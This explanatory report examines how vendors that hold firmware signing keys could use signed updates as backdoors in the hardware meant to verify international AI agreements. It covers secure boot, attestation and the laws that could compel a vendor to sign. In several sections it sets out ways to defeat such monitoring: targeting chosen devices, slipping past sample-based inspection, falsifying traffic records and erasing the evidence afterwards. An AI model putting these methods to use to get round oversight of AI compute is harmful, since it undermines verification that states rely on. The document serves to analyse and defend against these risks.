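# Vendor-controlled firmware, microcode and update channels as backdoors in roots of trust

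## How chips decide which code to run

Most modern computer chips depend on code that their makers can replace after sale. To stop anyone else from replacing it, makers build the chips to run such code only if it carries a valid digital signature, which can be produced only with a secret number called the signing key. Engineers call the component that checks the signature, together with its built-in code and keys, the root of trust, because every other security check on the device relies on it. Signed updates can serve as a backdoor, a hidden way around a device's protections, because whoever holds the signing key can change a chip's behaviour after buyers or inspectors have examined it, and the chip treats the change as genuine. Ordinary customers mostly accept this risk, but rival states may not if they want to verify an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) with hardware designed by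 a company in one of them, because that state's government might compel or persuade the company to sign an altered update.

### Firmware, microcode and signatures

The US standards agency NIST defines firmware as software that "provides low-level control for the device's hardware". It is stored in permanent memory, so it survives a loss of power. An AI server holds many separate pieces of firmware. Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that several components of a single AI accelerator (the specialised processor that trains and runs AI models) typically have their own firmware and come from different manufacturers. One server can therefore depend on the signing keys of several companies. Microcode operates at a lower level, inside a processor, and defines how some of the processor's instructions work. The processor's maker can patch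 microcode after sale too.

A chip uses two mathematical tools to tell approved code from any other code. The first is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, called its hash. The function SHA-384 always produces a hash of 384 bits, or 48 bytes. Changing a single bit of the file produces an unrelated hash. Cryptographers design these functions so that nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash, which allows a 48-byte hash to identify many megabytes of code.

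A signature scheme adds a pair of keys, a secret one for signing and a public one for checking. The maker hashes the code *m* with a hash function H, computes *s* = Sign(secret key, H(*m*)), and ships *s* with the code. A device that receives code *m′* computes its hash and runs Verify(public key, H(*m′*), *s*), which succeeds only if the maker signed exactly those bytes. The public key doesn't help anyone produce new signatures, so the maker can put it in every chip it sells. A valid signature proves that the holder of the secret key approved the code, but it is not evidence of what the code does.

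### Secure boot on a simple chip

Secure boot is a start-up process in which each stage checks the signature of the next before running it. One example is *Caliptra*, CHIPS Alliance's open-source root of trust, which chip designers build into larger data-centre chips. Its start-up specification describes the full process, which, slightly simplified, runs as follows.

1. At power-on the processor runs start-up code from read-only memory (ROM). The factory fixed this code in the silicon, and nobody can change it afterwards. The ROM code loads a firmware bundle, which contains the new code along with public keys and signatures.
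2. The ROM code hashes the bundle's list of the maker's public keys and compares the result with a 384-bit value in the chip's fuses, which are one-way switches that keep their setting for good. If the two differ, the boot fails. Fusing a hash in place of the keys saves space: one of the newer public keys in the bundle takes up 2,592 bytes, the hash 48.
3. Other fuses mark keys that the maker has revoked. The ROM code rejects a bundle that relies on one of them.
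4. The ROM code verifies the signature on the bundle's header. The header contains the hash of a table of contents, and the table contains the hash of each piece of code, so a signature on the short header covers everything.
5. The ROM code compares the bundle's security version number with a minimum in the fuses and rejects anything lower.
6. Finally it hashes each piece of code, checks the results against the table, and jumps to the first piece, the "First Mutable Code", which goes on to start the main firmware.

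Caliptra's header carries signatures from two parties, the maker and the device's owner, and the ROM code checks both. An owner can therefore hold back an update but cannot create one without the maker. OpenTitan, another open-source root of trust, divides signing by boot stage. According to its *Secure Boot* documentation, the "Silicon Creator", the entity that set up the chip at manufacture, signs the first replaceable stage, and the current owner signs everything after it. The Silicon Creator stays the same when a device changes owners, so each new owner has to trust it. It can also restrict code to particular devices by including their identity numbers in what it signs.

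These designs are unusually open. In a study for the research organisation RAND, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) observe that in typical products the hardware vendor alone approves code. Petrie and Aarne describe a common attack in which someone without the signing key replaces the firmware, then disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment of the signature check so that the check wrongly passes. This requires physical access to a device and careful timing. The holder of the signing key needs neither, and can use a single signature for every device of a model.

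### Rollback protection and attestation

A signature stays valid after the maker discovers a flaw in the code it signed, so an attacker can install an old version with a known hole and still pass the signature check. *Automotive HSMs* (Medam and Bruce, 2026), a study of security modules in car chips, treats this as a standard threat and lists the standard defense, rollback protection, which stores a minimum version number in fuses or a tamper-resistant counter. If the stored minimum is 7, the device accepts versions 7 and 8 but rejects version 6, even with a valid signature. Caliptra works this way, though it also has a fuse that switches the version check off. Because a fused minimum can only rise, it can block a return to older code that an inspector reviewed and approved, as well as to vulnerable code.

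Secure boot protects the device, but an outsider needs attestation to learn what code it is running. During start-up the device "measures" each piece of code by hashing it and recording the hash. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) explains that secure boot halts when a check fails, while measured boot only keeps a record for later. The device then signs the record with its own key and sends it to whoever requested it, who compares the hashes with reference values, the expected hashes of approved code. In Caliptra the record also covers the version number, the maker's public key, and whether the chip's debugging access is open or its version check is off. The chip derives its signing key partly from these measurements, so altered firmware results in a different key. *Mjolnir* (2026), a paper on flaws in root-of-trust firmware, also describes this design.

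In the Internet Engineering Task Force's attestation architecture, *RFC 9334*, the party that supplies the reference values is "typically a manufacturer". A match therefore shows that a device runs code its maker approved, but that code may still be unsafe.

### Why makers keep the signing key

Chips began requiring signed firmware to keep out malicious code, not to control customers. Firmware runs before the operating system and beneath it, so malicious software that gets into it is in a strong position. Regenscheid's *BIOS Protection Guidelines for Servers*, written for NIST, calls unauthorised changes to a server's start-up firmware a significant threat for this reason. If chips accepted unsigned code, anyone with access to a server could install it, maliciously or by mistake.

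Makers also need a way to fix flaws in chips they have already sold. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's roots of trust and related security features. A signed update can fix some vulnerabilities of this kind. A flaw in ROM or in the circuit usually stays for the life of the chip, and the last resort is to replace the chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million Nvidia H100 processors at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The need for repair is greater in products with long service lives. Medam and Bruce note that vehicles stay on the road for 10 to 20 years, during which cryptographic methods age, while the ROM and root keys often cannot be changed.

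So a treaty cannot order the vendor to destroy its key without leaving known vulnerabilities unpatched. Revoking the key is a partial answer. OpenTitan keeps four slots for each type of the Silicon Creator's keys, so that if a thief obtains one, chips made from then on can mark it invalid, though chips made earlier get no protection. Revocation of this kind does not stop a rightful holder from signing something harmful. Baker and colleagues suggest that it may be feasible to revoke an untrusted vendor's key and give the power of approval to a party that does the verifying, and other proposals require several parties to sign each update jointly, but both approaches still require someone to hold a key.

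### A US-designed device in a Chinese data centre

Suppose the United States and China agree to limit how they train large AI models, and each wants proof that the other is complying. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to get it. One is to use security features inside the AI chips. Another is to attach separate verification devices, hardware that measures or restricts AI computing so that states can check an agreement. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes one such device, a "Secure Gateway Device" on the link between a data centre and the outside world, where network taps capture the traffic for later checking.

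A similar device might sit in a data centre in China, where it records a sample of the traffic, signs the record, and keeps it for inspectors to compare with what the operator declared. In this example, a US company designed the device's main chip and holds the signing key for the firmware.

This example involves three roles. The vendor state, here the United States, has legal power over the chip's maker. The host state, China, is the one whose data centre is being inspected. The inspecting state, again the United States, does the checking. One state can hold two roles, and which two can change. The agreement binds both sides, so the same model of device would also sit in American data centres, where China would be the inspecting state and the United States would be both vendor state and host state.

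China has reason to worry in both places, but about opposite things. In its own data centre, it must fear that an update will make the device work against it. Baker and colleagues warn that monitoring devices could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. An altered device might copy out the secrets passing through it, or cut the data centre's link in a crisis. It might also sign a record of traffic that never took place, which China would have trouble refuting because it had agreed in advance to accept the device's signature as evidence. Current US politics will not ease these fears. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes a bill in Congress that would require location checks for advanced AI chips, to prevent smuggling to China. A member of Congress who supports the bill said that Nvidia had privately confirmed it could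 build the checks. A public legal requirement differs from a secret update, but the bill does show a vendor state seeking control over chips abroad.

In the American data centre, China faces the opposite risk, that the device will hide its host's violations. The US government could have the company sign an update that leaves forbidden training runs out of the record, and Chinese inspectors would then collect false evidence of compliance with valid signatures. Petrie and Aarne treat the two risks separately in their design goals for verification hardware. One goal is to rule out backdoors for surveillance or control, and the other is to rule out deliberate flaws that let insiders bypass the guarantees.

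A defence against one danger may not work against the other. Baker and colleagues propose that a host physically limit what a monitoring device can send and receive, often by keeping it off the internet. This helps China in its own building because the vendor cannot easily collect stolen data or send a command to many devices at once. It does not help China in the American building, where the host wants the malicious update and can carry it to the device by hand.

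*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that such an attack can undermine mutual verification even if no one carries it out, as long as states think it is likely enough. States that distrust the monitoring may demand full visibility into each other's computing. As a last resort, they may switch off their AI chips and let rival inspectors confirm that the power is off, losing the economic benefit of running AI on them.

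### Malicious updates and altered circuits

A vendor could also build a backdoor into the chip itself by altering the circuit during design or manufacture. Tampering at the design stage may have a precedent. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mention speculation that the US National Security Agency secretly put subtle weaknesses into two American encryption standards. Inspectors can look for an altered circuit, however, because it is physically present from the day the chip leaves the factory. They can review the design, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends, then strip randomly chosen finished chips layer by layer and compare scans of each layer with the approved design.

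Sampling works well against large-scale cheating but poorly against a handful of altered devices. If inspectors examine a fraction *p* of all devices and *n* of them are altered, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered device is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Aarne and Petrie calculate that inspecting one device in a thousand gives a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 altered devices. With ten altered devices, the same formula gives about 1%. This weakness matters because, in their view, an attacker may need to compromise only one device to smuggle out a powerful AI model.

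A malicious update changes the contents of a device's memory but leaves the circuit as the inspectors approved it, and it can arrive months after the last scan. Even a chip with a flawless circuit will run the update if it is validly signed, because the chip is designed to do so. Baker and colleagues therefore list two separate problems for hardware from an untrusted designer: checking that the circuit is free of backdoors, and making sure that the designer does not abuse its "usual authority to sign firmware updates".

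## How an update can undo an inspection

An inspection establishes what a device contained on the day of the test. Suppose the vendor of the traffic recorder in the American data centre wants it to leave a forbidden training run out of the records that Chinese inspectors depend on. The device passes inspection in its original state. The vendor then builds an altered image (the complete firmware file that a device loads), signs it with the genuine key and delivers it to the devices it has chosen, where it changes a measurement or a check until a later update replaces it with clean code. Rival states do not yet rely on such devices, so the evidence about these steps comes from ordinary commercial products.

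### Passing the inspection

At this stage the attacker needs only an unaltered device, so inspectors have no trace to find. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors randomly sample about one in a thousand finished devices, feed them unusual inputs, try to trigger their tamper defences and image their chips. As mentioned earlier, this sample has a 63% chance of catching at least one altered device if 1,000 are altered (1 − 0.999^1000), but the chance is only about 0.8% if eight are altered (1 − 0.999^8).

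Inspectors would have to test about 31% of all devices to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of eight altered ones. Even testing every device would miss an alteration made after the test. Inspectors could keep sampling after installation. If they tested a new sample of one in a thousand devices every month, and the eight devices stayed altered for a year, they would have about a 9% chance (1 − 0.999^96) of catching at least one, provided that the tests could recognise the altered code.

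### Building and signing the image

To build a working image, an attacker needs the source code, the build tools and people who understand both. A vendor has all of these, while an outsider has to break in. Intruders broke into SolarWinds, a US maker of network-management software, in an attack discovered in December 2020. *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by CrowdStrike, a security company that helped investigate, describes a hidden program on the server that compiled SolarWinds' Orion product. Every second, the program checked whether a build had started. When one had, it swapped one source file for an altered copy, waited for the build to finish and put the original back. Before the swap, it compared hashes of the files, probably to avoid a failed build, which would have made the developers look for the cause.

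SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* confirms that the intruders never modified the stored source code. A reviewer would have found nothing wrong with it, so inspectors who approve source code also need proof that the image was built from that code. The intruders left traces on the build server, including an encrypted log disguised as another program's. SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments and compares the results, so an intruder would have to alter all three. This would not stop a dishonest vendor, because it controls every environment.

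The next step requires using the signing key, but not necessarily possessing it. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, found that the intruders slipped the altered SolarWinds file into the company's normal release process, where it received a genuine signature. Kaspersky (2019) investigated a 2018 attack on the computer maker ASUS, in which the intruders altered the program that delivers ASUS updates and signed it with two of the company's genuine certificates. The certificates were hard to revoke because ASUS had also used them to sign at least 3,000 legitimate files. A month after Kaspersky's warning, ASUS was still signing new software with one of them.

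Both cases involved ordinary software, but a valid signature has the same effect for firmware. A vendor acting willingly or under legal compulsion would not have to break in anywhere. It might leave an entry in its own signing log, and it would certainly leave its signature on the altered image. Anyone with a copy of that image could show that the vendor's key had signed it, although the vendor could still claim that someone had stolen the key. The attacker therefore has good reason to prevent others from getting copies, or to make the image look harmless.

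### Acting only on chosen devices

The vendor could target particular devices by sending every device the same image with a condition in it. At start-up, the code hashes the device's serial number and compares the result with a built-in list. If it matches an entry, the device runs the altered function. Otherwise it works as before. If the vendor made a special image for each target instead, the image's hash would differ from the hash on every other device, and anyone comparing devices would notice.

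The ASUS attackers used this method. Their code hashed each computer's MAC address, the identifying number of its network hardware, and checked the hash against a table, which had 55 entries in one version and between 8 and 307 in others. Kaspersky extracted more than 600 target addresses in total, while over 57,000 of its own users had received the code. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2019-007* (2019) cites researchers' estimate of roughly 500,000 recipients overall. If the hash matched an entry, the code downloaded another program from the attackers' server. Otherwise, it wrote a small file containing some dates and did nothing else that a user would notice.

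A sample of one recipient in a thousand would have had only about a 45% chance of including a target (1 − 0.999^600), so tests of behaviour could easily have missed the attack. Reading the code was more promising because every recipient had a copy, but the code contained only hashes of the targets' MAC addresses. Kaspersky recovered all the addresses, which is feasible because MAC addresses are short and follow a known pattern. If the code instead looked for a chip's identity number, and that number were long and random, a reviewer would see that the code was looking for some device but could not work out which one.

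According to CISA, the altered SolarWinds software contacted the attackers' server after installation, and the attackers could then choose which victims to send further instructions. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded the software, but SolarWinds estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100. Servers without internet access were safe. Keeping a verification device off the internet would block this kind of remote selection, but it would not stop an image that carries its own list of targets.

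The condition can also be a device's settings or signs that someone is examining it. Kaspersky found related malicious code in video games from other Asian companies. The code stopped if the computer's language was Simplified Chinese or Russian, or if certain analysis tools were running. Firmware in a verification device could likewise return to normal behaviour whenever an inspector connected test equipment.

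### Three ways to deliver it

| Route | What the attacker needs | Can it reach an isolated device? | Likely trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | A connection to the device and control of the update server | No | Server logs and traffic records |
| Driver package | An operator who installs it on the host computer | Yes, if the operator carries it in | A copy with every recipient |
| Technician on site | Entry to the building | Yes | Visitor logs and camera footage, but perhaps no copy of the image |

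In 2021, Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed a restriction on its GeForce RTX 3060 graphics cards, which ran at half speed when mining Ethereum. Smith reported in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (2021) that the developer driver lacked part of the limiter, and that the cards accepted it because its signature was valid. The driver was widely distributed, so two technology sites soon noticed the error. Nvidia withdrew the driver but could not recall the copies users already had, which would work indefinitely. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (2021) reports that Nvidia then set a minimum driver version for cards shipped from mid-May, but earlier cards were unchanged.

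Far fewer people witness an update that a technician installs in person. This method suits a state that is both vendor and host, because the host controls who enters the building. During maintenance visits, Volkswagen installed an update in its cars that helped the company cheat on emissions tests.

### Changing the measurement

In its *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with the Department of Justice, Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars had software that recognised the standard driving patterns of US emissions tests. The cars met the legal limits during tests but emitted up to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxide on the road. According to the agreement, after parts failed in some cars, engineers suspected in 2012 that the software was straining the exhaust system by leaving cars in test mode on the road. They activated a function that also used the angle of the steering wheel to detect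 tests, because the wheel stays still on a test stand. Volkswagen installed the function in cars already in use when they came in for maintenance, and employees told regulators that the update was meant to improve the cars.

The cars had contained the cheating software from the start, so the update did not corrupt a clean product. But the manufacturer did use its own update channel to make a regulator's test less reliable, and it lied about the update's purpose. To do the same to a verification device, an attacker would need to know how inspectors test it and which part of the code produces the evidence. The change itself could be small, such as an instruction to skip traffic from certain servers.

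In Volkswagen's case, the traces were outside the software, in the cars' emissions and in company documents. Researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions on the road and found that two of the three cars they tested emitted up to about 40 times the limit. About 40 employees of Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi deleted thousands of documents, but the company later recovered many of them. Inspectors might detect a false traffic record in a similar way if they had an independent measurement to compare it with.

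### Removing the evidence

The attacker needs another signed image to remove the altered firmware only if the altered image raised the stored minimum version. Otherwise, the device will accept its original firmware again. A careful attacker would avoid raising the minimum because doing so would leave permanent evidence in the device's fuses.

According to SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, the intruders removed their code from the company's systems in June 2020, six months before anyone identified the attack. When Kaspersky raised the alarm about ASUS's update program, the current version was already clean. The archive of 2018 versions that ASUS handed over contained no infected files either, and the proof came from customers' computers. A verification device that overwrites its old firmware would hold no such proof, so someone else would need to have kept a copy.

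*On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes et al., 2020) analyses this gap for small embedded computers. Attestation describes the code that is present when the request arrives, but not what ran between requests. In one example, an attacker changes the software on sensors that measure a city's electricity use to falsify their readings, then restores the expected software just before the daily check. Checking at unpredictable times does not solve the problem, because malicious code can erase itself when a request arrives.

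Their remedy is a small circuit that records when the program memory last changed, in a protected area that the attestation report covers. Software on the device cannot rewrite this record, and inspectors can examine the circuit. But when updates are routine, a record of only the latest change cannot rule out tampering between inspections. If inspectors find version 7 in January and version 8 in June, with the last change in May, the record is equally consistent with one ordinary update and with an altered image that ran from February to May. Inspectors would need a record of every change to tell which happened.

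### Adding controls to chips already sold

An update can also give a chip a new function. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a design for "offline licensing", under which an AI chip stops working unless it holds an unused licence from a regulator. Because the licensing code would be firmware, an update could add it to chips that customers already own. Petrie concludes from public documentation that Nvidia's H100 appears to have the necessary security features, and roughly estimates that developers could produce a first version in three months and a more robust one in six.

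A licence is a small file, signed by the regulator, that contains a licence number, one chip's identity number and an allowance of clock cycles, the basic ticks of a processor. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use up in just under eight days. After secure boot, the chip goes through four steps.

1. It looks in its memory for a valid licence. The identity number must match, the licence number must be higher than any used before, the allowance must be reasonable, and the signature must pass a check against the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.
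2. If it finds no valid licence, it requests one and refuses to compute.
3. If it finds one, it stores the licence number securely, adds the allowance to a meter and runs normally.
4. It lowers the meter as cycles pass. At zero it halts and returns to the first step.

Customers would first have to install this firmware. Petrie suggests that governments could compel them to, or that access to future chips or a valid warranty could depend on it. Once a customer has installed it and raised the minimum version, the chip no longer accepts the older, unrestricted firmware. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a wider range of firmware controls against smuggling. A chip could shut down outside an authorised area, connect only to approved chips, or need permission before it switches from running AI models to training them. Neither work presents a tested system.

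Petrie lists many ways around the licensing design. An owner could reinstall old firmware if nobody had raised the minimum version, or exploit a flaw in any signed release at or above that minimum. Restoring an earlier copy of the chip's memory might make a used licence look new. Recording licences in fuses would prevent this, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits, which limits how many licences it can accept in its lifetime. Owners might also tamper with the meter, disable the halt, or stockpile licences in case the regulator stops issuing them. Physical attacks are hard to rule out without new hardware, though Petrie expects them to be difficult to repeat reliably across thousands of chips.

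The design also depends on two private keys. A chip owner who obtained the regulator's key could issue licences at will, so Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of them. The chip maker's key is more powerful because only the maker's signature protects the regulator's public key inside the firmware. The maker could sign an update that replaces that public key or drops the licence check. Petrie warns that a thief could steal the maker's key or an employee could introduce a backdoor, and extra signatures on the licences would prevent neither.

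## Whether a government could compel a signature

If a vendor is unwilling to sign a malicious update, its government could try to force it. Whether that would succeed depends largely on the country's laws, and an assessor can ask the same questions about each country. Does the law apply to companies that only make chips, or only to those that carry communications? Can it compel a company to write and sign new code, or only to hand over data it already holds? Can the government forbid the company to reveal the order? Who outside the government can block the order?

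The purpose of the update also matters, because most of these laws exist to help governments collect evidence or intelligence. An update that copies traffic out of a Chinese data centre would at least serve that purpose. A government would struggle to use a surveillance law to justify an update that makes an American data centre's records omit a training run, because that update collects nothing.

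### The order to Apple

The best public evidence on US law comes from a dispute over an iPhone used by one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI obtained a warrant to search the phone in December 2015. According to Clearinghouse's *In re Search of an Apple iPhone*, the FBI could not get past the passcode, and the phone would erase its data after ten failed tries. On 16 February 2016 the government asked a court to make Apple help, and Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym agreed the same day without hearing from Apple.

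The legal basis was the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions". The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* required Apple to disable the erasing function, let the FBI enter passcodes electronically, and remove the delays that software added between attempts. The order suggested that Apple supply a signed software file that would run from the phone's temporary memory without changing the installed operating system. Apple would build the phone's identifying number into the file so that it ran only on that phone. Apple could keep the phone at its own premises during the work and give the FBI remote access. Apple had five business days to object.

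The order to Apple was, in effect, an order for a targeted update. Under a 1977 Supreme Court decision, *United States v. New York Telephone*, a judge weighs how far removed a company is from the case, how heavy the burden on it would be, and how necessary its help is. In its brief, the U.S. government (2016) argued that Apple remained closely connected to every phone it sold because iPhones run only software that Apple has signed. The government could make the same argument about any chip maker that alone signs its firmware. Apple had estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. The government considered this burden modest for a company with more than 100,000 employees, and offered to pay.

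In a footnote to its brief, the government said it had not asked for Apple's source code and signing key because it expected Apple to like that even less, but suggested that handing them over "may provide an alternative that requires less labor by Apple programmers". It cited a 2014 appeals court decision against Lavabit, an email company held in contempt after failing to comply with orders that included surrendering a private encryption key. The appeals court ruled against Lavabit mainly because the company had not raised its arguments in time, so the case is weak support for seizing a signing key. Still, if a court could order a company to surrender its key, the government could write and sign its own code even if the company's engineers refused to help.

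### Apple's objections and the New York ruling

Apple (2016) replied that courts had used the Act only to make companies provide help they could already give. The government had cited a 1980 decision that made a telephone company program twelve computers to trace calls. Apple answered that this "programming" had consisted of a technician typing at a teletypewriter, and that the telephone company already traced calls for its own purposes. Apple would have to design and test a new operating system that it considered too dangerous to create. It also argued that the order would violate its constitutional rights to free speech and due process.

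Apple and the government also disagreed about the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA), which requires telephone networks to support wiretaps. Under one clause, CALEA does not authorise agencies to require "any specific design of equipment" from telecommunications manufacturers. Apple argued that this showed Congress had withheld the power. The government replied that the clause limits only CALEA, and that "manufacturer" there means a maker of network equipment, not phones. On that reading, the makers of most AI chips could not rely on the clause either.

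The two sides also disagreed about whether the software would endanger other phones. The government argued that anyone who stole the file and changed the identifying number would invalidate Apple's signature. Apple's engineer Erik Neuenschwander explained that Apple makes one operating system for all phones of a model and adds a device-specific signature during installation, so Apple could prepare the file for another phone in minutes. Both were right, because an identifying number in signed code restricts everyone except the holder of the signing key, and that holder is the party a rival state worries about. Once a company has built one compelled image, it can produce another with little extra work.

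While the California case was under way, a New York magistrate judge, Orenstein (2016), refused a similar request in *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc*. The case concerned an iPhone 5s from a drug investigation. The phone ran an older operating system that Apple could already unlock, and Apple had complied in at least 70 earlier cases, even supplying technical wording for the orders. Orenstein held that the Act fills gaps in the law and cannot give the government a power that Congress has considered but not adopted. He also found that all three *New York Telephone* factors favoured Apple. In his view, forcing a company to abandon its chosen position on privacy is a burden apart from any financial cost. The California order went considerably further because it required Apple to write new software.

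Neither dispute produced a binding precedent. On 21 March 2016, the government asked to postpone the California hearing because an outside party might be able to unlock the phone. A week later, the *Government's Status Report* (2016) stated that the government had the data and no longer needed Apple. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California then cancelled the original order in its *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order* (2016), without deciding whether the original had been lawful. In New York, the government had asked a higher judge to review Orenstein's decision, but it withdrew the request in April after someone supplied the passcode.

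Even if the government's reading is correct, the Act is poorly suited to verification devices. It helps a court act on a matter already before it, such as a search warrant. A government that wanted to alter traffic recorders in China would not normally have a warrant for them.

### Surveillance and assistance laws

Intelligence laws are a more likely basis. The table compares secrecy and outside review under four of them.

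| Power | May the company reveal it? | Who can block it? |
|---|---|---|
| US: directive under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act | No, it must help in a way that protects secrecy | A secret court, if the company objects |
| UK: technical capability notice | Only with the minister's permission | A judicial commissioner, who must approve it in advance |
| Australia: technical capability notice | Generally no, with up to five years in prison for disclosure | A second minister, who must also approve it, and the courts |
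| China: request under the National Intelligence Law | No, it must keep intelligence work secret | No outside court under the law's own terms |

In the United States, Section 702 lets the government direct an "electronic communication service provider" to give all the assistance needed to collect the communications of foreigners abroad. In 2024 Congress widened the definition to include other service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. A company that only sells chips fits this definition poorly, but one that also hosts or remotely manages them fits better. The statute does not mention writing or signing code, though the government could argue that "assistance" includes both. The 2024 renewal ran only to April 2026, so an assessor would need to check the text in force at the time of any agreement. Executive Order 12333, which governs much of the spying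 that US agencies do abroad, gives them no power to compel a company.

**United Kingdom.** The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 is more explicit about building new capabilities. A technical capability notice can require a telecommunications operator to provide specified facilities and remove encryption it has applied itself. The government can serve a notice on a company abroad. The minister must consider cost and technical feasibility. The definition of an operator includes anyone who provides or controls a telecommunication system, but it is doubtful that this covers a company that only supplies a component.

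Apple is the best-known recipient of such an order. In February 2025 the press reported that Britain had secretly ordered it to provide access to cloud backups whose encryption Apple could not undo, including those of users outside Britain. Apple stopped offering that encryption to British users and challenged the order at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. In April the tribunal refused to keep the existence of the case secret. The US director of national intelligence announced in August that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but in October the press reported a new notice that covered only British users. A government can therefore also put pressure on a vendor based in another country. A leak exposed this order within weeks, however, and Apple publicly withdrew the feature rather than quietly weaken it.

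Australia's Assistance and Access Act 2018 covers hardware companies, because its list of "designated communications providers" includes makers of components for communications equipment likely to be used in Australia. A technical assistance notice requires a company to use an ability it already has, while a technical capability notice can require it to build one. A company that receives a capability notice can ask for an assessment by a technical expert and a retired judge.

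The Act's main limit is that no notice may require a "systemic weakness", which it defines as one affecting a whole class of technology. The definition excludes a weakness that a company selectively introduces into devices connected with a particular person, though another clause forbids even a selective weakness if it is likely to endanger other people's information. If a vendor sent an altered image only to the traffic recorders of one data centre, the government could argue that the weakness was selective, because the operator is legally a person. The vendor would have a stronger objection if it had to send every customer the same image with a hidden list of targets, because the dormant code would be on all the devices. The limit therefore protects the general public better than it protects a chosen target, and a verification device in a known building is easy to single out.

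**China.** Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with law". Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to request that help. The law does not list types of company or kinds of assistance, so it covers a chip maker and does not exclude requests for new code. Whether it creates an enforceable duty to plant backdoors is disputed. Lawyers hired by Huawei, the Chinese maker of network equipment and AI chips, argued in a 2018 filing to the US communications regulator that it does not. The dispute is of limited use to an inspecting state, because the law does not give a Chinese company that wants to refuse an independent court to turn to.

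China also requires makers of network products to report a vulnerability to the industry ministry within two days of learning of it, under rules in force since September 2021. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) describes a penalty in the Cybersecurity Law, as it then stood, of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan for companies that failed to fix or report flaws and refused to correct the failure. These rules do not compel a signature, but they may make one unnecessary, because a government that learns of a flaw before the vendor has repaired it could use the flaw to bypass the signature check or to take over code that the vendor signed in good faith.

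### Public requirements for chips

Governments can also demand new chip functions openly. The Chip Security Act, the US bill on chip location checks mentioned earlier, dates from May 2025. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism could be "software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled", but regular on-site audits would also count, so the department could satisfy the Act without requiring firmware changes. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) identifies location signals from the chip itself as the toughest option.

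The Chip Security Act is close to becoming law. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a 3 December report that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had backed a group of chip measures for the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this was the last approval needed to attach the Act and two other bills, and that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. As of 4 December, the final text had not appeared. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) had recorded China's objections in July, a year after China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors.

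Since 19 November 2026, a separate US rule has required exporters to get a licence to ship advanced AI chips to any data centre, wherever it is, that supplies large amounts of computing to companies in countries already barred from buying those chips, such as China (TechPowerUp, *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*). The rule does not order firmware changes, but it gives the government leverage, because a vendor that depends on licences has a reason to offer monitoring before anyone demands it. Eleven days after the rule took effect, Nvidia made its location-checking software compulsory for foreign cloud companies that rent out its chips.

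China can read a public requirement and refuse to buy the chips, which it could not do with a secret order. But a lawful tracking function could make a malicious update easier to hide. Code that identifies and locates each device would normally look suspicious to a reviewer, but if the law required such code, the reviewer would have to work out whether it did anything more.

### Other routes to a signature

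A government may not need a legal order, because it can ask or pay the vendor to cooperate, or own the vendor itself. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 100 countries, and weakened many of the machines to read the messages. The arrangement stayed largely hidden until journalists published its internal history in 2020, and buyers could not have discovered the risk by checking Swiss law alone.

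Agencies can also place or recruit an employee, break into the vendor's build system as the SolarWinds intruders did, or steal a signing key. Stuxnet, the malware discovered in 2010 that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, included drivers signed with apparently stolen keys belonging to two Taiwanese hardware companies. These methods work even in a country whose law forbids compulsion, although an agency that steals a key must still write working firmware without the vendor's help.

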